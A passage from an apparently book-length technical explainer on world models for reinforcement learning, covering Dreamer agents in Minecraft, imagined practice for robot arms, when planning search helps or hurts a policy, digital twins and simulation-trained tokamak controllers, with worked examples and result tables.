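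Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v$ is the critic's estimate of a state's value, and $T$ is the last step of the rollout. The continuation flag $c_t$ is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997 and $\lambda$ is 0.95. (The DreamerV3 papers print $v_t$ inside the brackets, but the standard definition uses the next state's value, as does the first Dreamer paper.)

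Suppose that in one rollout the kitchen robot grips the glass, which earns nothing, and then sets it on the tray, which earns 10 and ends the episode. The critic had valued holding the glass at 6. The return from the second step is 10, and the return from the first is

$$0 + 0.997 \times (0.05 \times 6 + 0.95 \times 10) \approx 9.8.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0, the target would have been about 6, because it would have relied only on the critic's old estimate. The critic actually predicts probabilities over a range of returns, which suits a grip that usually earns 10 but occasionally loses 50.

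The actor learns from the difference between the return and the critic's estimate. If the critic had expected 5.5 before the grip, the result was 4.3 better than expected, and training makes that grip more likely in similar states. A small bonus for varied behaviour keeps the actor trying alternatives. When returns are large, Dreamer divides these differences by the usual spread of returns, so the same settings work for games with scores in the thousands and games with scores of a few points.

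### DreamerV3 on 150 tasks and in Minecraft

Reinforcement learning programs usually need retuning for each new kind of problem. Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, 3D mazes and simulated robots. It matched or beat most of the specialised methods they compared it with. On Atari it did better overall than MuZero with much less computation, although EfficientZero still had the highest score on the benchmark that allows only two hours of play. DreamerV3 scored 1,852 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where MuZero had scored 0. But PPO, a standard algorithm with no world model, scored 2,368, so imagined practice doesn't explain the improvement over MuZero.

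DreamerV3's hardest test was Minecraft, where a player who wants a diamond has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then make iron tools, in a landscape that is different every game. DreamerV3 learned without human demonstrations. In each game, it received one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items. It found at least one diamond in each of ten training runs within 100 million steps, or about 2,800 full-length games. Each run took about nine days on one graphics card.

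DreamerV3 could find diamonds, but not reliably. Hafner and colleagues reported in the 2023 version that it obtained one in only 0.4% of games at the end of training. The researchers had also simplified the controls so that the program could craft an item with a single command instead of moving objects around a menu with a mouse. The program also received a list of everything it was carrying.

### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

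DreamerV3 had to play Minecraft to learn it. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned entirely from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. It saw only the screen and used an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent network with two transformers, the type of network used in language models. The first, with 400 million parameters, compresses each video frame. The second, with 1.6 billion, predicts the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in four passes, where a typical video generator would need 64 or more. It can therefore produce 21 frames a second on one graphics card, slightly faster than the game runs.

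Training has three phases. The world model first learns to predict the recordings. Then the researchers add a policy, which learns to reproduce the players' actions, and a reward predictor, which learns to detect when a task is complete. In the last phase the policy trains in imagined rollouts, with a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation. This phase uses only whether the return was higher or lower than expected, not by how much, so a task with large rewards can't dominate the others.

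Two precautions keep the world model from becoming too optimistic. First, only the policy receives the name of the current task. If the world model received it too, it might learn that iron tends to appear when the task is to mine iron, whatever the player does. Second, the world model trains on an ordinary sample of the recordings, while the policy imitates clips in which the player succeeded.

The researchers tested the world model by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4 also needed mouse and keyboard data for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings to get most of the benefit of having it for all of them.

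The agents then played 1,000 hour-long games each. The table gives the percentage of games in which they obtained each item:

| Item | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before imagined practice | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
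| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

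VPT is an OpenAI agent that imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. Gemma 3 is a Google model trained on text and images, which the researchers adapted to play by imitation.

The last two columns isolate the effect of imagined practice. It made little difference to the early items, which the imitating policy already obtained nearly every time, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to make one from 17 minutes to 13. A policy trained by imitation from scratch made an iron pickaxe in only 0.6% of games, so most of the improvement over that baseline came from what the network had learned by predicting video.

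People also supplied the overall plan that the agents in the last four columns followed during the games, a fixed list of 25 subtasks that began with ten logs and ended with diamonds. When the researchers trained the world-model-based imitator without named tasks, it made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games, compared with 16.9% with them. VPT had no such list, so its low scores can't be compared directly with those of the four agents that did.

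Hafner and colleagues say that the model is far from a full copy of the game. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. The researchers also trained it on video of real robots and manually controlled an imagined robot arm, but they did not train a robot policy.

### Imagined practice for physical robots

In 2022 DayDreamer applied an earlier version of the method to four physical robots, including a four-legged one and an arm. More recent work usually starts with a policy that already imitates people and uses a world model to improve it.

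In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) improved such a policy without any practice on the real robot. Their world model, a recurrent one like DreamerV3's, learned from six hours of people moving a Franka arm around a table with a cabinet and drawer. The original policy turns random noise into a movement, so changing the noise changes the movement. They left that policy unchanged and trained a small network to choose the noise, using only imagined rollouts. A separate network classified each rollout as a success or failure.

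The original policy succeeded in 50–55% of trials on three tasks. Imagined practice raised the success rate by 40 percentage points for opening a drawer, 20 for moving a slider and 30 for switching on a light. With 20 trials per task, a gain of 20 points is only four extra successes, but all three tasks improved. The robot learned the tasks one after another and kept its gains because the world model also generated practice on the earlier tasks. Without that practice, it lost about half of those gains.

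*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports a similar gain. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, while π0.5 averaged about 61%.

The quality of the world model affects how much a policy gains from training in it. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two world models, giving each the same amount of real interaction, simulated experience and policy training. On four real-robot tasks, policies that practised in the model that followed actions more faithfully scored 12 to 24 points higher. *WorldSample* (2026) warns that a policy that relies heavily on imagined rollouts may learn from events that would not happen on a real robot.

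### Searching now or practising beforehand

After training, Dreamer chooses each action just by encoding the latest observation and running the actor. It can react quickly to a slipping glass, while a planner has to simulate many possible responses first. Dreamer does its imagined practice during training and can reuse the resulting policy any number of times.

Neither training in imagination nor planning before each action consistently performs better. In *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the first Dreamer averaged 823 points on 20 simulated control tasks, against 332 for PlaNet, which searched in a similar world model before each action. But Dreamer also had a critic to estimate rewards beyond its planning horizon, which PlaNet ignored, so the timing of the simulation doesn't explain the whole gap. Tharwat and colleagues made a closer comparison on eight simulated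 robot tasks. The original policy succeeded 63.7% of the time. Using the world model to choose among its proposed actions raised this to 65.1%, while training the policy in the same model raised it to 79.8%. Alver and Precup, however, found that modern forms of decision-time planning can match or outperform background planning, the category that includes Dreamer's imagined training, even when the task changes.

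A planner can take on a new goal more easily than a trained policy can. V-JEPA 2-AC needs only a photograph of the new goal, because its world model predicts results without judging which are desirable. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a planner that reached success rates of 70% and 60% on new real-robot tasks after its world model had trained on ten failed attempts and no successful ones. Dreamer 4's policy can switch between the 20 tasks it practised, but a different task would require more training. That training could take place in imagination if the world model covered the relevant objects and there were a way to score the results.

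The two approaches also differ in when they can detect a wrong prediction. A planner predicts the result of its next action and then observes the actual result, so it can compare the two at every step. *GreenWAM* (2026) measured how prediction accuracy relates to success for a robot model that predicts video along with its actions. In simulated scenes unlike those in its training, the model succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and 27% of those with the least accurate. Early errors were also a sign of likely failure, since episodes with accurate predictions over the first 100 steps succeeded twice as often as those with poor ones. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a robot that uses prediction error to hold back from acting when its model is unreliable.

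A Dreamer policy makes no such prediction when it acts, unless engineers keep the world model running beside it as a monitor. This matters less in the original cycle, because the actor regularly returns to the real environment and its failures there become training data for the next version of the model. A policy trained wholly offline isn't tested in the real environment until someone deploys it. If its world model wrongly predicted that a wet glass is easy to grip, the policy may have practised that grip thousands of times, with every imagined success reinforcing it. Failing the first real test in Minecraft would only lose a game, but the first real test of a policy that chooses drug doses would involve a patient.

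Researchers can run some checks before deployment. Tharwat and colleagues had a second world model that had never seen the tasks they wanted to teach. They trained one set of policies to imitate real demonstrations of those tasks and another to imitate the model's versions of the same demonstrations. The first set succeeded 74.9% of the time and the second only 19.6%, so they did not use that model to teach the new tasks. They could run this check because they already had real demonstrations and an environment in which to test the policies.

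## What search adds to a policy, and when it makes it worse

The third premise of the argument for acting through a simulator was that search finds better actions than the policy would choose alone. Researchers can test this by running the same trained system with and without search. The measured effect ranges from a large gain to a large loss, and the simulator's accuracy explains only part of the variation.

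### MuZero without its search

MuZero can play without search by following its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search mattered far more in Go than in Atari. In Go, the program kept getting stronger with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as its searches in training, and it matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. Across the Atari games, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations. The policy network played well alone because training had pushed it towards the moves that earlier searches selected.

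Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated the benefits of search during training from its benefits during the final test. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: three Pac-Man and Atari-style games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and control of three simulated bodies. They scored each version on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full version of MuZero gets 100%.

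| Where MuZero used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training, but not in the test | 90.3% |
| In training and in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training, so the policy that scored 90.3% without search in the test had still been trained with it. Search during the test helped strongly on only two tasks, 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the program swings up a two-jointed pendulum. During training, searching just two steps ahead gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

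Hamrick and colleagues found that increasing the number of simulations at test time from the usual 10–50 to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points on the seven tasks other than Go. When they replaced the learned model with the true simulator, extra search raised scores by only about 2 points, so the model's errors were not the main limit on the program's performance.

Search might be more useful in situations that the policy wasn't trained on. To test this, the researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then put them in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. Searching with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but their scores levelled off well below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

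### Planners that correct a robot's policy

A robot policy that imitates people has not learned from its own searches, so it leaves a planner more mistakes to correct. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the imitation policy π0.5 in control of a simulated arm and lets a planner take over only when the task stops progressing. A learned value function estimates how close the policy is to finishing. When the estimate gets worse, the planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for variations on the policy's proposed actions, executes the first few actions of the best sequence, and hands control back. The same value function scores the imagined results, so the planner looks for situations from which π0.5 can finish by itself.

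The test used ten tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a bottle on a rack. π0.5 succeeds 98% of the time in the standard version, so the researchers shifted the objects and the arm's starting position until failures were common. They then ran 3,000 pairs of trials, with each pair starting from identical conditions and only one of the two trials using the planner. The planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. It succeeded in 369 trials that π0.5 failed alone, and failed in 102 that π0.5 completed alone.

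The largest gain was in opening the middle drawer, where success rose from 66.7% to 93.7%. π0.5 had often chosen the wrong drawer. In one of the wine bottle tasks, success fell by one percentage point because the world model sometimes predicted a grasp that didn't happen, and the robot knocked the bottle over.

On four of the tasks, Crosby and colleagues compared the planner with other ways of using the same recorded runs. π0.5 averaged 65.2% alone and 80.9% with the planner. Retraining all 3.3 billion parameters of π0.5 on its own successful runs gave 78.2%. Two methods that trained a replacement policy from the recordings reached only about 40%, because they discarded what π0.5 had already learned. But the planner needed 200 labelled runs of the policy for each task, and the world model also trained on 53 minutes of human demonstrations.

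On a real Franka arm, a different policy opened a lunchbox with a soft cloth lid in 40% of 120 trials. With the planner, it succeeded in 60% of 50 trials. The planner stayed inactive in 16 of those trials, all of which succeeded. It took over at least once in the other 34, and 14 of those succeeded. The system therefore detected every failure in time to intervene, but its corrections often didn't work.

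A simpler method is to let the policy propose several actions and use the simulator only to choose among them. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) applies this to π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Choosing among eight proposals raised π0's success rate on 16 simulated tasks from 65% to 77%.

Search can also make a competent policy much worse. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained a small system on 206 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, and measured the largest share of the target that the block covered in each attempt. The policy alone averaged 72.1%. Adding search, starting from the policy's own proposal, cut this to 43.8%. The world model had learned only from actions that the demonstrators chose, so it was unreliable about the alternatives that a planner has to compare. After Pandya added simulated results of other actions to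 the model's training data, search reached 78.4%. A plain imitation network with no world model averaged 78.3%, but completed the task less often (23.3% of the time, against 32.8% for search).

### Why a perfect simulator may not help

Better training data repaired Pandya's planner, but some failures remain even when every prediction is right. The task from Chang and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which only one action is right at each step, shows why. The right action moves the program along a chain of states towards a reward, and all the others lead to a dead end worth nothing. If a planner perfectly simulates $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions, with $A$ possible actions at each step, its chance of finding the one right sequence among $A^n$ is

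$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^{n}}\right)^{m}.$$

With 10 possible actions at each step and 1,000 random rollouts, the chance of finding the right three-step sequence is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The chance falls to just under 10% at four steps, about 1% at five, and one in ten million at ten. Getting back to 63% at ten steps would take ten billion rollouts.

The example also includes a perfect value function, which a program could use directly to solve the problem. It would try each of the ten actions once and take the one that leads to a state with a value above zero. Sampling from a decent policy would also help. If the policy picked the right action half the time, about one ten-step sequence in 1,024 would be right, and 1,000 rollouts would find one with a probability of about 62%. This is why TD-MPC2 takes some of its candidate action sequences from a policy.

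Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, found the same problem in working planners. Their simulated tasks included going through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room and pushing a cube to a target. When they replaced the learned world model with the environment's true dynamics and left the search unchanged, success fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on the doorway task and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on the cube task. In 86 of the 87 doorway failures and 127 of the 139 cube failures, the recorded searches contained no candidate that would have reached the goal.

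Gao and colleagues then returned to the learned world model and improved the candidate action sequences. Their system starts the search from a recorded demonstration with a similar start and goal, and adds a second learned score for how well an action sequence suits the current start and goal. It reached 99.2% on the doorway task and 94.7% on the cube task, well above what the original search had achieved with perfect predictions.

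The score used to rank action sequences can also fail. Many planners, including V-JEPA 2-AC, choose the sequence that ends closest to a picture of the goal, which can be the wrong choice when the task requires a detour. In experiments with a perfect simulator and five-step rollouts, Alrasheed and colleagues measured 92% success when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. With a learned world model, success at twenty steps was 40%.

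Longer rollouts can reach further, but they take more computation and make the right sequence of actions harder to find. For distant goals, replanning with a learned model and five-step rollouts succeeded in 30% of episodes. Extending the rollouts as far as the goal raised this to 47%, and giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) describes how to find such subgoals without an expert. The method links the situations in the world model's training recordings into a map, finds the shortest route to the goal, and has the planner aim for a point a few moves ahead on that route.

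A more accurate simulator may not be better for planning. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Among three versions of the planner's world model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on the distant goals.

### The same search helps TD-MPC2 and harms MR.Q

Chang and colleagues looked for the same effect in two systems that learn to control simulated bodies. TD-MPC2 normally searches before each action, while MR.Q acts on its policy without searching. Like TD-MPC2, MR.Q learns to predict what follows an action, but only to form useful internal representations. Because the two have similar networks, the researchers could test the effect of search by adding TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removing it from TD-MPC2.

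On 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run up to 1,000, search raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 and lowered MR.Q's on all 12. Model accuracy doesn't explain the difference. On a task where a one-legged robot has to stand up, MR.Q's error in predicting the next states was less than an eighth of TD-MPC2's, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 28 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 236. On the equivalent task with a humanoid, search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. On five tasks from another collection, Gym, search lowered both systems' scores on four.

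### Overestimated values

Chang and colleagues trace the damage to the value function that scores the end of each short plan. Both systems train it with a rule of this form:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

The value $Q$ of an action is the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the action the policy $\pi$ would take next. When the policy also controls the robot, the robot soon tries that next action, and the result corrects any mistake in $Q$. When a search controls the robot, the robot usually takes a different action. $Q$ is then trained on the actions the search chose, but its training targets still use the values of actions the policy would have chosen, which the robot may never have tried. Errors in those values remain and spread to the values of earlier states. Because the policy learns to pick the actions with the highest $Q$, the errors that matter are mostly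 overestimates.

The measurements fit this account. After the researchers added search to MR.Q, its value function overestimated future reward in nearly every environment measured. Search helped MR.Q in only one environment, the one with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimates were high in the five environments where search hurt it.

Hamrick and colleagues had found a related problem in MuZero. They replaced its tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn instead of favouring those the policy rates highly. Performance fell sharply, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, the program had tried each action once after five simulations and took the one with the highest value. It did much worse than the policy network alone, probably because the value function was wrong about actions that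 the policy rarely took.

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to train ten value functions and use the lowest estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,10\}} Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

Value functions trained from different random starting points tend to give similar values to familiar actions and different values to unfamiliar ones. Suppose three of them rate a kitchen robot's usual grip at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1, and rate a grip it has never tried at 4, 6 and 9. The untried grip has the higher average, 6.3 against 6.0, so a planner that uses averages would choose it. A planner that uses the minimum compares 4 with 5.9 and keeps the usual grip, but it will sometimes reject an unfamiliar action that is better.

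The resulting system, MRS.Q, adds TD-MPC2's three-step search to MR.Q and takes the minimum both in training and when scoring plans. The researchers tested it on more than 50 simulated tasks, using the same settings for all of them. Scores in the Gym column are relative to a standard algorithm, whose score is set to 1, and scores in the other columns are fractions of 1,000. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, with or without detailed hands.

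| System | Searches before acting | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search added | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Taking the minimum of ten value functions removed most of the harm search had done to MR.Q. Even then, search clearly improved on the policy alone only on HumanoidBench. The difference on Gym was within the margin of error, and MR.Q without search still did slightly better on the Control Suite. With two value functions instead of ten, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. Using the same ten-function minimum in TD-MPC2 raised its average on all four sets of tasks, but only by 0.02 to 0.11.

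### Telling search failures from scoring failures

A planner may fail because it never tried a good action or because it tried one and ranked something worse above it. More search could fix the first problem but might aggravate the second. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tell the two apart by using tasks for which they already have a solution. If $c(a)$ is the predicted distance from the goal after action sequence $a$, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of candidates the planner considered, and $\bar{a}$ is the known solution, they label a failure a *search failure* when

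$$c(\bar{a}) < \min_{a \in \mathcal{C}} c(a).$$

In that case, the planner would have chosen the known solution if it had tried it. Otherwise, they label it a *scoring failure*.

The main type of failure differed between four simulated environments. In PushT, another version of the T-shaped block task, search failures made up 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. They also made up 19 of 25 failures in a task that required going through a door to get past a wall. In Metaworld, a set of object-handling tasks, all 67 failures with the first model were scoring failures. The researchers also found only scoring failures in a simulated kitchen.

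In Metaworld, the distance measure worked well on the images that actions really produced, rating a random success above a random failure 94% of the time. That figure fell to 54%, close to chance, when the measure was applied to the world model's predictions of those images. Jia and colleagues attribute the drop to the planner picking the actions that the model overrates most.

They then tried a search four times as large. With the first world model, it raised the number of PushT tasks solved from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld it found plans with better predicted scores in nearly every task, but the number solved went from 45 to 43 out of 112. The contrast was less clear with the second model, where the larger search solved only two more tasks on PushT and seven more on Metaworld, and the Metaworld gain could be chance.

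The best way to use recorded demonstrations also differed between tasks. In PushT, starting the search from action sequences recorded in similar situations solved about 80 of 96 tasks, while averaging the sequences and executing the result without a world model solved 44. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging 30 recorded sequences solved 127, while using a world model to choose among the same 30 solved at most 87. But averaging solved only 13 when the researchers looked up recordings without information about where the robot's hand should end up.

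The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. The researchers kept the PushT tasks fixed and stored the world model's numbers at decreasing precision. With the first model at three bits per number, every failure became a scoring failure, and a search started from demonstrations solved none of 96 new tasks, compared with 86 at full precision. Averaging, which doesn't use the model, solved 53 at both precisions. Jia and colleagues point out that comparing success rates would have led to the same choice of method in every case, so the diagnosis is more useful for explaining failures than for choosing a remedy. The diagnosis also requires a known solution, which a robot facing a new task won't have.

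Pandya tested candidate generation and scoring separately by replacing one at a time. Using the true simulator to score the learned system's candidate plans raised coverage of the target by 12.2 percentage points. Using it to generate better candidates for the learned model to score made no detectable difference.

Some planners fail because they score a plan at the wrong step. In model predictive control, a robot might plan ten steps, execute two, and then plan again, so it may never reach the step-ten state used to choose the plan. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that this can make a usable world model look bad. Scoring the state at the end of the executed steps instead fixed the problem on PushT and a two-room navigation task, and scoring every step along the way helped on a broader set of tasks. Neither was enough when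 the route to the goal went through a distant door. The best single scoring rule reached 26.5% there, while a planner that gave a local controller a series of waypoints reached between 78.8% and 92.7%.

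## Digital twins and engineered simulators

The world models described so far learned nearly everything they predict from recordings or play. Engineers who run jet engines, cooling plants or fusion experiments can often write down much of the physics in advance, so their simulators have to learn only a few unknown quantities from data. If they also keep the simulator up to date with one particular machine, they have a digital twin.

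The term "digital twin" came from planning work at NASA around 2010, and many early twins tracked wear in airframes and aircraft engines. The National Academies now apply it to any natural, engineered or social system, including tumours and cities. They require a twin to take in data, make predictions and inform decisions, and they treat the two-way link between the model and the system as most important.

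### What counts as a twin

An architect might build an energy model to decide how large a cooling plant a new office needs. If nobody updates the model with measurements after the building opens, it is an ordinary simulator rather than a digital twin, even though it describes one building and its predictions inform an expensive decision. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Opportunities and Challenges for Digital Twins in Atmospheric and Climate Sciences* (2023), Yuyu Zhou of Iowa State University described a model that estimates the hourly energy use of every building in a city. It already had automatic calibration, but Zhou treated adding live sensor data as the step that would turn it into a twin.

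A live dashboard shows the current temperature of every room, and staff act on what they see, but it doesn't predict anything. A trend line would add some prediction, but it still couldn't help staff choose a setting, because it would be the same whatever they did next.

A weather forecast is harder to classify as a digital twin. Forecasters combine observations with a model to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, run the model forward from there, and repeat as new observations arrive. People use the result to decide whether to evacuate a town, but they can't use it to change the storm. The National Academies also count decisions about where to point sensors as part of the loop between model and world, so using a forecast to send a research aircraft to measure a developing storm would complete the loop in a limited sense. The workshop's speakers disagreed about how much the label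 adds. Venkatramani Balaji saw digital twins as a continuation of decades of modelling, while Umberto Modigliani emphasised their use for "what if" scenarios. Gavin Schmidt of NASA said that no digital twin of the climate exists. For planning, the label matters less than whether someone can test actions in the model that they could also take in the world.

### The cycle of measurement and decision

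A working twin repeats six steps:

1. Measure the real system.
2. Estimate its current state from the measurements.
3. Calibrate the model by adjusting its parameters to fit the data.
4. Run "what if" cases, one for each candidate action.
5. Choose an action and carry it out.
6. Compare the outcome with the prediction, and use the difference in the next round.

The second step is necessary because sensors are noisy and don't cover everything. If one thermometer hangs beside a door and another has failed, the twin has to combine the remaining readings with its earlier prediction to estimate how warm the building is. The state, such as the temperature, changes from minute to minute, while parameters, such as how well the walls insulate, usually change slowly. The National Academies point out that many twins have to track changing parameters too.

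The cycle can take a fraction of a second in a wind farm's control system, or weeks for a cancer patient whose doctors update the twin after each scan. The twin may send a command directly to the machine, or a person may make the decision.

### A cooling plant with one wrong parameter

Suppose a digital twin sets the cooling plant of an office building. Once the temperature has settled, the plant must remove heat as fast as it enters:

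$$Q = U\,(T_{\text{out}} - T_{\text{in}}) + G$$

Here $Q$ is the cooling power, and $G$ is the heat from people and computers. $U$ is the heat-loss parameter, which gives the heat that passes through the walls and windows for each degree of difference between inside and outside. (In summer that heat flows inwards.)

It is 34 °C outside, the target is 24 °C, and $G$ is 20 kW. The twin's value for $U$ is 4 kW per degree, but the window seals have worn and the true value is 5. The twin tries three settings:

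| Cooling power | Temperature the twin predicts | Temperature the building would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kW | 26.5 °C | 28 °C |
| 60 kW | 24 °C | 26 °C |
| 70 kW | 21.5 °C | 24 °C |

Planning with the twin gives a setting of 60 kW, and the building settles at 26 °C. The twin's physics is right, but one parameter is 20% too low, so the setting is 10 kW below what the building needs.

The size of the error depends on the weather. On a 26 °C day, the twin would set cooling to 28 kW when the building needed 30 kW, and the office would be 0.4 °C too warm. Engineers who tested the twin in spring could reasonably have called it accurate.

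Comparing the outcome with the prediction reveals the mistake. The plant ran at 60 kW and the temperature settled at 26 °C, so the calibrated value is $U = (60-20)/(34-26) = 5$. On the next hot day, the twin selects 70 kW and the temperature reaches the target.

### What calibration cannot fix

Now suppose the seals were fine and $U$ really was 4. The extra heat came from the afternoon sun, which added 8 kW through the windows, and the twin's equation has no term for sunlight. The building still settles at 26 °C with 60 kW of cooling, so calibration again raises $U$ to 5, but this time that value is wrong.

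On the next sunny afternoon, the twin chooses 70 kW of cooling and the building settles at 23.5 °C, which is close enough to seem like a success. On an equally hot but cloudy day, it chooses 70 kW again and the temperature falls to 21.5 °C. Calibration then moves $U$ back to 4. The walls haven't changed, so a value of $U$ that rises and falls with the weather suggests that the model lacks a mechanism. It doesn't show which mechanism is missing, so someone has to think of sunlight, measure it and add it to the equation.

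More data of the same kind won't help, because no value of $U$ is right for both sunny and cloudy days. A neural network could learn a correction if its data included sunlight, but it has the same problem with causes that nobody recorded. Schmidt made a similar point about climate models at the 2023 workshop, saying that machine learning doesn't overcome systematic biases or reveal missing processes.

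### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers distinguish three kinds of check. *Verification* tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. *Validation* tests how well the model represents the real system for its intended use. *Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far the predictions could be from the truth and how much each source of error contributes.

The cooling twin with $U$ at 4 would pass verification because it solves its equation without error, but it would fail validation on a hot day. If its engineers knew only that $U$ lay between 4 and 5, the twin could predict that 60 kW would bring the building to between 24 and 26 °C. A server room's operator might then choose 70 kW, since overcooling does less harm than overheating.

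The National Academies want validation of a digital twin to continue throughout its life, because the machine, its sensors and the decisions that depend on the twin all change. The machine may also enter conditions far from any that engineers considered at the start.

There was little evidence that digital twins improve decisions when the National Academies reviewed them for a 2024 report. The report says that twins had more publicity than demonstrated success, and quotes Mark Girolami, chief scientist of the Alan Turing Institute, who called the evidence base "seriously lacking" in 2022. Many of the most advanced twins were custom projects that required a lot of expertise. In medicine, many researchers thought that twins were not yet used in practice to make decisions.

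### Fusion controllers trained in simulation

Fusion research offers a more direct test, because researchers have trained controllers in a simulator and then run them on the real machine. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, inside a ring-shaped chamber. Stretching the plasma vertically improves performance but makes the plasma unstable. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, and a plasma that escapes control can damage the machine.

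*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that controlled TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. It was trained in FGE, an engineered simulator that calculates how the plasma responds to the magnetic coils. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages for all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner, took 16 seconds per movement, long enough for this network to issue 160,000 sets of commands. A controller this fast has no time for a long search before each command, so all the simulated training took place beforehand, as it does in Dreamer.

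Conventional designs use separate control loops for the plasma's current, position and shape. Degrave and colleagues instead specified the plasma they wanted in a reward and trained a network to set the voltages. On the real TCV, the network controlled tall plasmas and others with complicated shapes, and it held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

The network controlled the plasma less accurately than conventional methods in some respects, and each new task took a long time to learn. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, worked on both problems. They trained their network on 1,000 copies of FGE at once. Loosening the tolerance for solving the simulator's equations from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand made training two to three times as fast, with little effect on the simulated results. A redesigned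 reward made the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurate in simulation. Other changes cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. Experiments on TCV confirmed the simulated improvements.

Tracey and colleagues also gave the network a running total of its past errors. Control engineers call this *integral* feedback, and it can compensate for a wrong simulator without identifying what is wrong. In the cooling example, a controller that kept adding power while the building was above 24 °C would eventually reach the right setting, whether the cause was worn seals or sunlight. Integral feedback works when the error can be measured and there is time to correct it.

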